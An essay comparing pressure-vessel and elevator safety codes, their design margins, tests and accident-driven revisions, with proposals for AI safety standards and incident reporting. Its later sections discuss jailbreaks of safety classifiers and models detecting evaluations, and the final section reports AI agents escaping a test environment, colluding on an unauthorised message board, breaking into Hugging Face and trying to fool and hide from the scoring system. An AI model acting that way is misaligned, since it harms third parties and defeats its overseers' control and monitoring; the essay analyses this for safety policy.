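Section VIII, Division 1 of the code covers most pressure vessels other than boilers, which have a similar formula of their own in Section I. Under Division 1, the wall of a cylindrical shell must be at least this thick:

*t* = *PR* / (*SE* − 0.6*P*)

- *t* is the minimum thickness, in inches.
- *P* is the pressure the designer allows for inside the vessel, in pounds per square inch (psi).
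- *R* is the inside radius, in inches.
- *S* is the allowable stress, the greatest pull the code permits on each square inch of that steel at that temperature.
- *E* is the joint efficiency, a number no greater than 1 that lowers the allowable stress to account for the weld.

Most of this formula follows from the reason boilers split lengthwise. Pressure puts a stress of *PR*/*t* on the plate, so the wall must be at least *PR*/*S* thick to keep the stress from exceeding *S*. The 0.6*P* corrects for thicker walls, in which the steel near the inner surface is under more than the average stress. The rule states that the designer must use a different formula if the wall comes out thicker than half the radius or the pressure exceeds 0.385*SE*.

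Suppose a vessel has a radius of 24 inches, a design pressure of 200 psi and an allowable stress of 20,000 psi. The answer then depends on how much of the weld the maker X-rays. Hexagon's *Joint Efficiency for Longitudinal Seams*, a help page for design software, gives the three usual values of *E*:

| X-rays of the weld | *E* | *PR* ÷ (*SE* − 0.6*P*) | Minimum thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 1.00 | 4,800 ÷ 19,880 | 0.24 in |
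| Spot checks | 0.85 | 4,800 ÷ 16,880 | 0.28 in |
| None | 0.70 | 4,800 ÷ 13,880 | 0.35 in |

Hexagon describes joint efficiency as a measure of how well a weld seam has been inspected. A maker who inspects nothing needs 43 per cent more steel than one who X-rays the whole seam, even if the welds are equally good. The maker can often choose whichever option is cheaper, but the code requires full X-rays for some vessels, such as those that hold lethal substances.

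The thickness normally depends on the lengthwise weld. The stress on a weld that runs around the vessel is half as large. According to Engineers Edge's *Stress in Cylindrical Shell Long Seam Equation and Calculator*, that weld therefore affects the thickness only if its efficiency is less than half that of the lengthwise one, or if wind or the vessel's supports bend the shell.

Steel rusts, so designers add a corrosion allowance to the thickness of the vessel wall. An allowance of an eighth of an inch would bring the fully X-rayed vessel to 0.37 inches, about 50% thicker. The code does not generally set this allowance, according to Lower, Oland and Rose (2022), in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on the boiler code. The user must choose it, because the user knows what will go into the vessel. If the user specifies none, the maker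 must record this in the vessel's paperwork.

### The design margin

The allowable stress of 20,000 psi comes from a rule too. At ordinary temperatures, the allowable stress is the lower of two figures: the steel's tensile strength (the stress that breaks it) divided by 3.5, and two-thirds of its yield strength (the stress that permanently stretches it). A common vessel steel, SA-516 Grade 70, has a minimum tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000 psi. These give 20,000 and about 25,300 psi, so the designer uses 20,000. Further limits apply at high temperatures, where steel slowly stretches under a steady load.

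The 3.5 is the design margin, the ratio between the load at which a part should fail and the load the code allows. Lower and colleagues explain that the margin covers uncertainty about the material, the loads, the welding, the shape and the design method, which engineers find difficult to measure separately. The code has no method for calculating the pressure at which a vessel will burst, so nobody can calculate a design's true margin from the code alone. Experiments suggest the nominal figure is about right. In the 1970s, the University of Kansas burst vessels designed under Division 2, a stricter set of rules that then had a margin of 3. The vessels' calculated margins ranged from about 2.8 for a stainless steel to 3.2 for a high-strength steel.

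ASME started with a margin of five, allowed four during the Second World War to save steel, and made four permanent in the 1950s. It lowered the margin to 3.5 in July 1999, after trying the change in two Code Cases. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) presents the technical argument. It reviewed burst tests and failure records, compared the code with those of other countries, and argued that steel, welding, examination and testing had all improved since the 1950s. Competition was presumably part of the reason, since a manufacturer who builds to a code with a lower margin buys less steel.

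With full X-rays, the example vessel would need a wall of 0.35 inches at a margin of five, 0.28 at four and 0.24 at 3.5. A second report in the same bulletin considered a margin as low as 1.8, but ASME has been more cautious. The 2021 edition of Division 2 has a margin of 3 for one class of vessel and 2.4 for another, and in return it requires much more analysis, including a check on whether repeated loading could crack the vessel. For Grade 70 steel, a margin of 2.4 would not have its full effect, because the limit of two-thirds of the yield strength is reached first.

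The boiler code began with a large safety margin when engineers knew little, and ASME reduced it over eighty years as they learned more. That seems a sensible order for any new technology, provided that somebody is collecting test data, such as the results of burst tests on boilers.

### The pressure test

A calculation is valid only if the maker used the right steel and welded it properly, so the code also requires a pressure test to catch gross mistakes. In the 2021 edition, a boiler must hold water at 1.5 times its maximum working pressure, and a Division 1 vessel at 1.3 times, with an adjustment if it will run hot. If the maker tests with air, a Division 1 vessel needs to hold only 1.1 times, presumably because compressed air stores enough energy to make a failure dangerous. The maker then lowers the pressure and examines the joints for leaks. If a Division 1 vessel has visibly changed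 shape, the authorized inspector, who is independent of the maker, can reject it.

The example vessel would be tested at 260 psi. Its nominal bursting pressure is about 700 psi, so the test gives no direct evidence about most of the design margin. Lower and colleagues stress that the test is not meant to confirm a vessel's bursting strength. It shows that the vessel doesn't leak and has no gross defect on the day of the test. The Brockton boiler also had no leaks or gross defects in 1891.

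They also found two requirements for boilers that can conflict. During the test, at 1.5 times the working pressure, the stress in any part may not exceed 90 per cent of its yield strength. But a part designed to the full allowable stress of two-thirds of yield would reach 100 per cent. The designer therefore has to keep the working stress to 60 per cent of yield. Even a century-old code has conflicts like this, but because the rules are numerical, anyone can find them with simple arithmetic.

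### Ropes, governor, safeties and buffer

The early elevator code had rules that were even easier to check. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3* reprints several from 1921. Gaps in a passenger car's openwork walls had to be too small for a two-inch ball to pass through. The cover on most freight cars had to hold 150 pounds at any point. The 1925 edition added tests of the elevator's rated capacity.

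A falling car is a harder problem, and the elevator code deals with it through a series of devices, starting with the ropes. A modern traction elevator, in which a grooved wheel drives the ropes by friction, normally has at least three steel ropes. For passenger elevators, their combined breaking strength must be between 7.6 and 11.9 times the load, with the higher figures for faster cars.

The speed governor is a wheel that the moving car turns through a separate rope, with weights that swing outward as the wheel speeds up. On most elevators, a switch on the governor first cuts the power and applies the brake. If the car still speeds up, the governor trips, at no less than 115 per cent of the car's rated speed, and grips its own rope. As the car keeps descending, the stationary rope pulls a linkage that forces the safeties, which are wedges or jaws on the car, against the guide rails. Because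 the governor responds to speed and not to a slack hoisting rope, as Otis's 1854 device did, it also stops a car that a faulty machine is driving downwards with every rope intact.

The last device is the buffer, a spring or oil-filled cylinder in the pit for a car that runs past the bottom landing. An oil buffer must be able to stop a car moving at 115 per cent of its rated speed with an average deceleration no greater than gravity, *g*. Its stroke must therefore be at least *v*²/2*g*, where *v* is the car's speed when it hits the buffer. For a car rated at 500 feet per minute, *v* is 9.6 feet per second and the minimum stroke is about 17 inches. A buffer that short would do little for a car in free fall from the twentieth floor, which the safeties should stop long before it reaches the pit.

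The designer of each device assumes that an earlier one has failed. An inspector can test the devices separately, for example by tripping the governor by hand to see whether the safeties hold.

### Load, strength and margin in an AI model

In a boiler rule, the load is the pressure, which the vessel's owner must state. Lower and colleagues warn that following the code guarantees nothing if conditions are harsher than the owner specified. For a general-purpose AI model, the load would be what people ask it to do, how often, and with which tools. The developer cannot list all this in advance. Some of the load also comes from people searching for the model's weakest point, whereas steam presses equally on the whole shell.

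A steel mill also doesn't know what its customers will build, so the boiler code divides the work. The mill shows that samples of its plate reach a minimum strength, and the designer of each vessel works out the load. A model's developer could likewise certify a few general properties, such as how often the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document, and a company building an email assistant could design around that figure. But the company has no way to calculate how the failure rate will change once the model has access to a real inbox, whereas the vessel designer has a formula that connects the mill's test to the finished shell.

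The closest thing to a model's strength is probably the effort needed to make it misbehave. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) for filters that block dangerous requests and answers about subjects such as chemical weapons. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method for extracting detailed answers to most forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic, which made the filters, put a more practical version online as a public challenge, and four people got through all eight levels within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

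Hours of skilled attack are a real unit, and a standard could set a minimum number that a model must withstand. However, the number of hours a model can withstand falls whenever attackers get better, even if the model stays the same. A newly published paper can therefore make a model easier to break, while it has no effect on the strength of a steel plate.

A design margin needs a scale on which more is safer. Thicker steel is nearly always safer, although too much reinforcement around an opening can shorten a vessel's life under repeated loading. For an AI model, the gap between what it can do and what would be dangerous is a better candidate than how many requests it refuses, since refusing medical questions can also hurt people. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used this gap, requiring new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and a buffer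 between the capability level that triggered safeguards and the level that caused concern. The size of such a buffer is mostly a guess, as was ASME's original design margin of five.

AI standards could also borrow the idea of joint efficiency. The boiler code doesn't require makers to X-ray every weld, but those who don't must use more steel. Similarly, a developer that lets outsiders examine its model thoroughly might be allowed a smaller safety margin, while one that doesn't might have to limit the model to fewer users or less powerful tools.

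The pressure test is the hardest part to copy for AI. A sound shell that holds 260 psi will hold 200, because a higher pressure is a harder version of the same test. Prompts have no such order, so a model that withstands a week of expert attack may still give a terrible answer to an oddly worded question from a teenager. Unlike steel, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

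Every boiler needs its own test because every weld is different, but copies of an AI model are identical, so a developer can spend far more on testing one of them. This advantage disappears if customers retrain the model or connect it to new tools, as many do.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, avoids these difficulties by regulating the company instead of the model. It requires the company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. An outside certifier can check all of this. But a company could follow the whole standard and still release a model that often gives dangerous answers, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may do so.

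*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) sorts technical standards into five types: specifications, test methods, procedures, guidelines and definitions. According to the paper, a product or organisation can typically conform to, or be measured against, only the first three. The thickness formula is a specification and the pressure test is a test method. ISO/IEC 42001 is closest to a procedure. Winfield and Studley single out three international AI standards, which cover vocabulary, the governance of organisations that use AI, and a list of the qualities an AI system should have, but none of these sets a pass mark for a model either.

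ASME also regulates how companies work. A manufacturer must show that it has a quality control system before it can certify a vessel, and it must still make the wall thick enough. Good welding records make it easier to trust that the wall is made of the steel assumed in the calculation. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, could support a product rule for AI in the same way if one existed. A management standard is also easier to keep up to date than a product standard, since "assess the risks" still makes sense after the model changes. That may be why ISO and IEC had a management standard ready before anyone had a good product standard.

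### How quickly a fixed test wears out

AI developers already have thousands of benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions or tasks. Winfield and Studley call them informal standards because nobody has put them through the drafting and approval that a standards body requires. They trace the word "benchmark" to rifle testing, in which a tester fixed the gun to a bench and compared the spread of the shots, though others trace it to surveying. Fixing the gun removes the marksman's effect on the result, which is useful for comparing rifles but doesn't show who will use them.

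Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., March 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, and the best model tested solved about 7 per cent. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva model reached 50 per cent, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022). In September 2024, OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that its o1 model had solved about 95 per cent of a sample of 500, and that the benchmark no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

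Although MATH measures ability rather than safety, a regulator might well use such a test to decide which models need extra safeguards. If a legislature had set the threshold at 50 per cent in March 2021, the rule would have covered no model at first. By September 2024, the test could not have distinguished a model that had just become worrying from one far beyond that point. A committee on the boiler code's two-year cycle could have replaced the test only in the 2021 and 2023 editions.

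The boiler code avoids this problem by setting the test pressure as a multiple of the vessel's rated pressure. An inspector tests a 200 psi vessel at 260 psi and a 2,000 psi vessel at 2,600 psi, so the committee doesn't have to revise the rule when manufacturers build stronger vessels. Some AI standards could similarly require the number of simulated attacks to grow with the number of users, or require the developer to use its most capable model as the attacker. Such a rule would last longer than a list of questions, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

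### What critical systems demand

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of computer systems in aircraft and nuclear plants, think AI developers underestimate how much evidence a critical system needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the traditional process in eight steps. For an autopilot, they would look roughly like this:

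1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways the sensors fail.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold a set altitude.
3. Find the hazards, such as the nose dropping without a command.
4. Write safety requirements, with an acceptable rate of failure.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
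8. Put the evidence and reasoning into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

By their account, the problems arise in step 5 and the steps that feed it, and no accident in a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7. They cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Better testing would not have helped much if the software was doing what its specification required.

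Almost every step is difficult for general-purpose models. Nobody knows everywhere people will use them, which undermines steps 1 to 5, and nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its answers, which undermines steps 6 and 7. Developers therefore have to test the model from the outside, with random questions and simulated attacks, and Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give "very low confidence". Critical systems may need failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby argue a developer cannot achieve by applying everyday methods more diligently.

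Their most useful idea is that a test result needs a theory to take it "from something measured to something useful". The thickness formula is one such theory. The mill measures the force that breaks a small sample of steel, and the formula, together with the design margin, converts that measurement into the thickness a wall needs to hold. Without the formula, the mill's figure would be as hard to use as an AI benchmark score.

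### Whether AI safety can be measured yet

Simple statistics support their pessimism. If a model gives no dangerous answers in *n* randomly chosen trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After ten thousand clean trials, the true rate could still be about three in ten thousand, which at a billion requests a day would mean 300,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones real users will ask.

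Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial reply in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each question would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most questions have a tiny probability, but a few have much larger ones, and the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the size of the sample. This pattern let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. This is a real theory connecting a measurement to a useful prediction. Its weak point is the load, which here means the questions the model will face. The forecast holds only if later questions come from the same mix as the tested ones, and a new group of users, or an attacker with a new trick, would change the mix.

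*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with their general ability. A developer could improve its results on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, which might be more dangerous in other ways. A standards committee should probably reject any safety test that a model can pass simply by being more capable.

One could also object that Bloomfield and Rushby set too high a standard by starting from aircraft. The first boiler code came out before engineers had a good theory of how cracks spread, and today's code still provides no way to calculate when a vessel will burst. A rough theory and a big safety margin were enough to start with. But the committee knew that thicker steel was stronger, and it could learn from failures that happened one vessel at a time. A flaw in a widely used AI model is in every copy, so the people writing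 a standard for the worst risks can't count on learning gradually from accidents.

For some uses, developers can avoid measuring the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple, separately tested devices that keep a system within safe limits. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without following everything in the core. An elevator governor is also a guard, which measures only speed and works whatever made the car go too fast. A company that lets an AI model make payments could add a separate program that blocks any transfer above $500 or to an unknown account, and an inspector could test that program without understanding the model.

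A guard needs something simple to measure, such as an elevator's speed, and many harms from AI have no measure that simple. A filter for questions about chemical weapons has to judge meaning, so it is usually another AI model, and it may miss the same things as the model it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume two different systems will fail independently. The elevator code requires the governor to have its own rope, separate from the ropes that hold the car. An AI standard that relied on a second model would need some evidence that the two models wouldn't fail for the same reason.

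## How accidents change the rules

The safeties under an elevator car can stop it only when it is falling. For most of the twentieth century, the American elevator code relied on the ordinary brake to stop a rising car. The code committee changed the rule only after cars had crashed into the tops of their shafts.

An accident changes a code only if someone reports it, an investigator finds the cause, someone who knows the cause proposes a new rule, the committee passes it by ballot, and ASME publishes it in the next edition. Even then, the rule may not apply to the machine that caused the accident. ANSI's *ASME A17.1-2025* explains that the elevator code applies only to new installations, apart from certain sections. A separate code, ASME A17.3, covers older elevators, but only in places that have adopted it. Adding new protection to old equipment, called retrofitting, is usually the slowest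 step.

### Cars that crashed upwards

A traction elevator's car hangs from ropes with a counterweight at the other end. The counterweight weighs as much as the empty car plus about 45 per cent of the load the car can carry, which reduces the work the motor has to do. On an elevator rated at 7,000 pounds, the counterweight is about 3,150 pounds heavier than the empty car. If the brake fails, the heavier side goes down. On about nine trips in ten that is the counterweight, and the car speeds upwards until it hits the structure above.

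In *Elevator Safety*, Barkand, an engineer at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, cites at least 18 such crashes in five years, some causing serious injuries or deaths. Barkand traces the problem to the 1920s. The engineers who wrote the early code described the devices they had and required everyone to install them, but did not list the failures the devices were supposed to guard against. Such a list would probably have included a car running away upwards.

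Two accidents in 1987 started the change. In February, an elevator car crashed upwards at a coal mine in western Pennsylvania, which put the elevator out of service for two months. The state's mine-safety bureau set up an advisory committee, which found four workable forms of protection. The bureau then required protection on every existing counterweighted mine elevator from December 1991. In August, a construction elevator at Scotia Plaza in Toronto had a fatal accident. Four days later, the executive committee for the Canadian code began to consider the hazard, and its rule took effect in April 1990. The rule listed the parts that might fail and the resulting dangers, and set performance criteria for any protective device.

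The American committee started just as promptly. In a September 1987 report, ASME's mechanical design committee analysed the failures and proposed requiring a way to stop a rising car without relying on the machine's own brake. But new American elevators did not need a second, independent brake until the 2000 edition of the code, according to a trade association statement in Elevator World's *Elevator Door Safety and Accident Prevention*. The same edition required a way to detect a car moving with its doors open, which can crush a passenger in the doorway.

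Barkand attributes such delays to a deadlock that could affect almost any safety technology. Committees hesitate to require a device that isn't fully developed, and manufacturers can't justify developing it unless someone has to buy it. In this case, elevators in the Netherlands had already been using a device since 1957, a brake that clamps the suspension ropes. The first one in the United States went into a Pennsylvania coal mine in September 1989. Federal engineers operated it 3,430 times in 30 days and a smaller version 146,836 times in their laboratory. Government testing like this can break the deadlock, because the committee no longer has to take the manufacturer's word that the device works.

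Older elevators outside the mines have taken longer. The trade association complained in 2012 that few American jurisdictions had adopted A17.3. The ASME (2023) edition of that code has a section on rising cars and unintended movement. In New York City, owners of older elevators whose brakes depend on a single plunger have until January 1, 2027 to add a second plunger or protection against unintended movement, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *Compliance and Filing Requirements for Existing Traction Elevators with Single Plunger Brakes*. That deadline is more than 39 years after the accident in Toronto, even though the system worked in this case.

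### The gap between the doors

A home elevator usually has two doors at each floor. The outer one, on the landing, swings open like a closet door. The inner one, on the car, is a folding door or a metal gate. A small child can open the outer door, step into the space between them and pull the outer door shut. If someone on another floor then calls the elevator, the interlock, which is meant to keep people from falling into an open shaft, locks the outer door and the car moves. A parent then can't open the door to reach the child.

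The industry has known about this danger since at least the early 1930s. In 1931 Otis patented an inexpensive guard that fills the space behind the outer door, and the next year it warned elevator owners, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *The Elevator Design Hazard That's Been Killing Children for Decades*. The 1937 code limited the distance between a swinging outer door and the car gate to four inches on all automatic passenger elevators. The first code for home elevators, in the 1950s, kept that limit. Massachusetts set a stricter limit of three inches in 1955.

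In 1981, ASME raised the limit for home elevators to five inches. Andrew Cash, a lawyer who represented an injured boy's family, looked for the reason but found none. In *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children's Safety*, Filippone and Koshak point out that the committee apparently did not use detailed measurements of small children that had been available since 1971. Their criticism comes from inside the industry, since both had served on ASME's elevator committees and Koshak had been a director of codes and standards at ThyssenKrupp Elevator.

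A five-inch gap between elevator doors is very hard to defend. Research on railings had found that almost no child aged one or over could pass through a four-inch opening, but about half of those aged 13 to 18 months could pass through a five-inch one. At six inches, virtually every child under six could get through. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later concluded that head size mostly determines whether a young child fits between elevator doors. If the child's head is too big for the space, the outer door can't close, so the car shouldn't move.

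Folding car doors, which came onto the market in the early 1990s, further widened the real gap. A folded door has peaks pointing towards the landing and valleys pointing away from it. Manufacturers told installers to measure from the outer door to the peaks, so an elevator could pass at five inches with a gap of more than seven inches at the valleys. Filippone and Koshak consider this a plain misreading of the code, which set an unconditional maximum. But the code did not specify where to measure, and inspectors often accepted the manufacturers' method.

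### The committee says no

In August 2001, eight-year-old Tucker Smith died in the seven-and-a-half-inch space between the doors of an Otis elevator at an inn in Bethel, Maine. The elevator dated from about 1930. After a settlement with the family, Otis installed free guards on about 4,000 elevators and warned other manufacturers. In 2003 it wrote to one of them, National Wheel-O-Vator, which made home elevators and later became part of Thyssenkrupp.

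ASME's committee on home elevators began discussing the gap in 2005. Calvin Rogler, Michigan's chief of elevator safety, proposed going back to four inches and told the committee that accidents in this space "have been deadly". Richard Gregory, an elevator consultant, described the death of a ten-year-old boy in Michigan and said that products already on sale could close the gap. Minutes from September 2006 to June 2007 show that the majority repeatedly rejected a smaller gap and clearer instructions for measuring it.

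Employees of the manufacturers took part in these discussions. In *Thyssenkrupp Access Corp* (2021), its legal complaint against the company, CPSC alleges that they included the manager of the task group on this issue and the committee's vice-chairman. A tighter rule would have forced the manufacturers to change products they were selling, and could have encouraged lawsuits over those they had already sold. This doesn't prove that the employees acted in bad faith, and people who build elevators belong on an elevator committee.

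Cost was probably not a strong argument against the change, because manufacturers had been selling elevators in Massachusetts under a three-inch limit for half a century. Comparing accidents there with those elsewhere would have shown how much the extra inches mattered, but nobody was keeping a national count.

National Wheel-O-Vator built one of its Destiny elevators in September 2007, three months after the last of those minutes. On Christmas Eve 2010, three-year-old Jacob Helvey got caught between its doors at home in Atlanta and suffered permanent brain damage. The gap measured about five inches to the peaks of the folding door and seven and a half to the valleys.

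The committee nearly made matters worse in 2013, when it was ready to approve instructions that would have let designers measure to the nearest point of the car door. A member of the larger standards committee above it objected and persuaded the others to reject the change. The extra layers of review prevented a mistake in this case, although they also slow down good rules.

By May 2016 the committee had changed its position and agreed on tighter clearances for the next edition, according to the CPSC's log of the meeting. The 2016 edition, published that November, limited the gap to four inches for five combinations of doors and required the doors to be stiff enough that a child could not push them apart.

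### A petition and more accidents

The Helveys' lawyers and two safety advocates had meanwhile asked the federal government for a mandatory limit of four inches, measured to the farthest point of the car door (CPSC, *Petition Requesting Rulemaking on Residential Elevators*, 2015). They also asked for a recall to fix elevators already in people's homes. CPSC left the recall out of the petition because its rules allow petitions only for regulations, which apply to future products.

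In April 2017 the commissioners voted four to one to deny the petition. The CPSC (2017) letter explains that the new ASME limit would address the hazard, and that manufacturers would probably comply once states adopted it. Of the 16 accidents the petitioners submitted, nine had happened outside homes and four did not fit the hazard described in the petition. Two of the other three lacked enough detail to show whether the elevator was in a home. The agency's main database held eight more possible cases since 1981, including five deaths, but staff could not establish the cause of any death.

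The decision was defensible for new elevators, since a federal rule would have largely duplicated ASME's. But it did nothing about the danger to children from elevators already installed. Frankel, in *Another child crushed by home elevator*, puts their number at 300,000 to 500,000. A two-year-old boy in Arkansas had died in one of them less than three months before the vote.

Thyssenkrupp had already tried a voluntary fix. From 2014 it offered guards to customers who paid 75 per cent of the cost. The CPSC alleges that the company distributed about 422 of them, compared with at least 16,872 elevators made between 1996 and 2012. Each landing needs its own guard, so fewer than 3 per cent of the elevators could have received one. The company claimed not to know where its elevators were, so it wrote to its dealers and asked them to warn their customers. Frankel found no sign in court documents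 that any dealer warned them.

In August 2019 the agency's acting chairwoman issued a public warning and wrote to state governors. Four of the five commissioners refused to join the warning because they thought it too weak. One of the four, Elliot Kaye, had voted against the petition because the new ASME limit seemed adequate. Kaye (2019), in *Statement Of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye on the Deadly Hazard*, had already called on manufacturers and installers to fix existing elevators for free. The letter to Utah's governor never reached the office that handles elevator safety, and the state's law excluded home elevators anyway. That November, a four-year-old boy near Salt Lake City was pinned under an elevator built in 2000. His father and uncle freed him with a car jack, and he recovered.

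The agency sued Thyssenkrupp's home-elevator company in July 2021. The company argued that the agency had closed an investigation in 2014 and denied the petition in 2017, but it agreed to a recall in September 2022. Three other manufacturers recalled about 69,000 elevators (Consumer Reports, *Consumer groups welcome CPSC actions to keep children safe*). A fifth, Custom Elevator, announced its recall more than a year after a seven-year-old died in one of its elevators at a North Carolina holiday home (CPSC, *Custom Elevator Recalls Residential Elevators Due to Child Entrapment Hazard*, 2022). North Carolina had already passed a law, named after the child, on elevators in rental homes, and it took effect two days after the recall (Elevator World, *CPSC Recalls Approximately 1,700 Home Elevators*).

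### Where the evidence went

The committee and the CPSC both made decisions with only part of the evidence. When Tucker Smith's family sued, Otis at first disclosed seven child deaths. The family's lawyer, Terry Garmey, called lawyers who had handled elevator cases until he reached one who had represented a dead child's family in New Jersey. Many of the papers in that case were under a protective order, which bars lawyers from sharing what they learn from the other side. After a court lifted the order, Garmey learned that elevators had killed or badly injured 34 children between 1983 and 1993 in New Jersey and southern New York alone. He also learned that somebody had deliberately destroyed a hard drive holding 70 years of records.

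The CPSC's national search had found eight possible cases in 35 years. The agency looked only at home elevators, while many of the children in Otis's files lived in run-down apartment blocks. But the danger is the same in an apartment block, an inn and a house, and sorting accidents by type of building made it look smaller in each.

No public body had to keep a complete record of accidents, and voluntary reporting worked badly. In 2017, a two-year-old girl got between the doors of an elevator at a rented beach house in North Carolina, and her father pulled her out unhurt. When he filed a report on the CPSC's website, the agency rejected it because he had left out the manufacturer and model, which he didn't know.

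The mine elevators differed from home elevators in several ways. A mine has an operator the authorities can find and inspectors who already visit. The operator also loses weeks of work after a crash, which gives the company its own reason to want a solution. And Pennsylvania's regulator had the power to order a retrofit and used it. Home elevators belong to families who mostly own one each and may never have heard of the danger. Insurance Journal reports that about 80 per cent of Washington State's nearly 3,300 home elevators predate the newer rules the state adopted in October 2018.

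### Reporting duties for AI

California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced AI models to report some accidents. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law defines involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

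The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

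The elevator accidents suggest that both definitions leave out too many events. The girl at the beach house was unhurt, and only some of the 18 upward crashes seriously injured or killed anyone. If regulators had counted only casualties, they would have missed much of the evidence for the rule on rising cars. A register of AI incidents should include near misses and accept incomplete reports, since a member of the public may not know which model a product used.

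Secrecy is another weakness. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Some confidentiality is justified, because companies report more freely if competitors can't read the reports, and a description of a security flaw could help an attacker. But a standards committee that sees only annual totals can't tell which rule to change. It needs individual cases with their causes, even if names and technical details are removed.

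### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of cybersecurity problems. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

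A reporting deadline would not have helped much here, because it runs only from when the developer finds out. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. It is also unclear whether either law required a report. The agents tried to hide their actions from the test's automatic scoring system, which might count as deception under the Californian law, but a lawyer could argue that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that led the attack was an unreleased prototype.

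Hugging Face published its investigation on July 29. OpenAI followed on August 26 with a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and could talk to OpenAI's staff. They state that the report notes every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

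According to early reports, the agents broke in to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. A rule based on the first explanation might have required developers to guard their answer keys better without addressing the main problem.

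However, OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the events of July 7 to 13. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs, some of them weeks before the breach. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those weeks. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. At the Brockton inquest, by contrast, neither the factory nor its insurer decided which weeks the witnesses could discuss.

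METR had asked for more in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that AI companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, which is enough to start a register now.

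The changes announced after the break-in were to OpenAI's own systems, where the company said it had broadened its monitoring and was isolating models under test more strictly. There is no sign that a standards body changed a rule in response, and it is hard to say which rule it would have changed. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how to contain an agent during a test or how quickly an alarm must reach someone who can stop the agent. After the Toronto accident, a committee with a code to amend took up the problem within four days. The Hugging Face investigators finished their report quickly, 37 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack, but there was no such committee to take it up.

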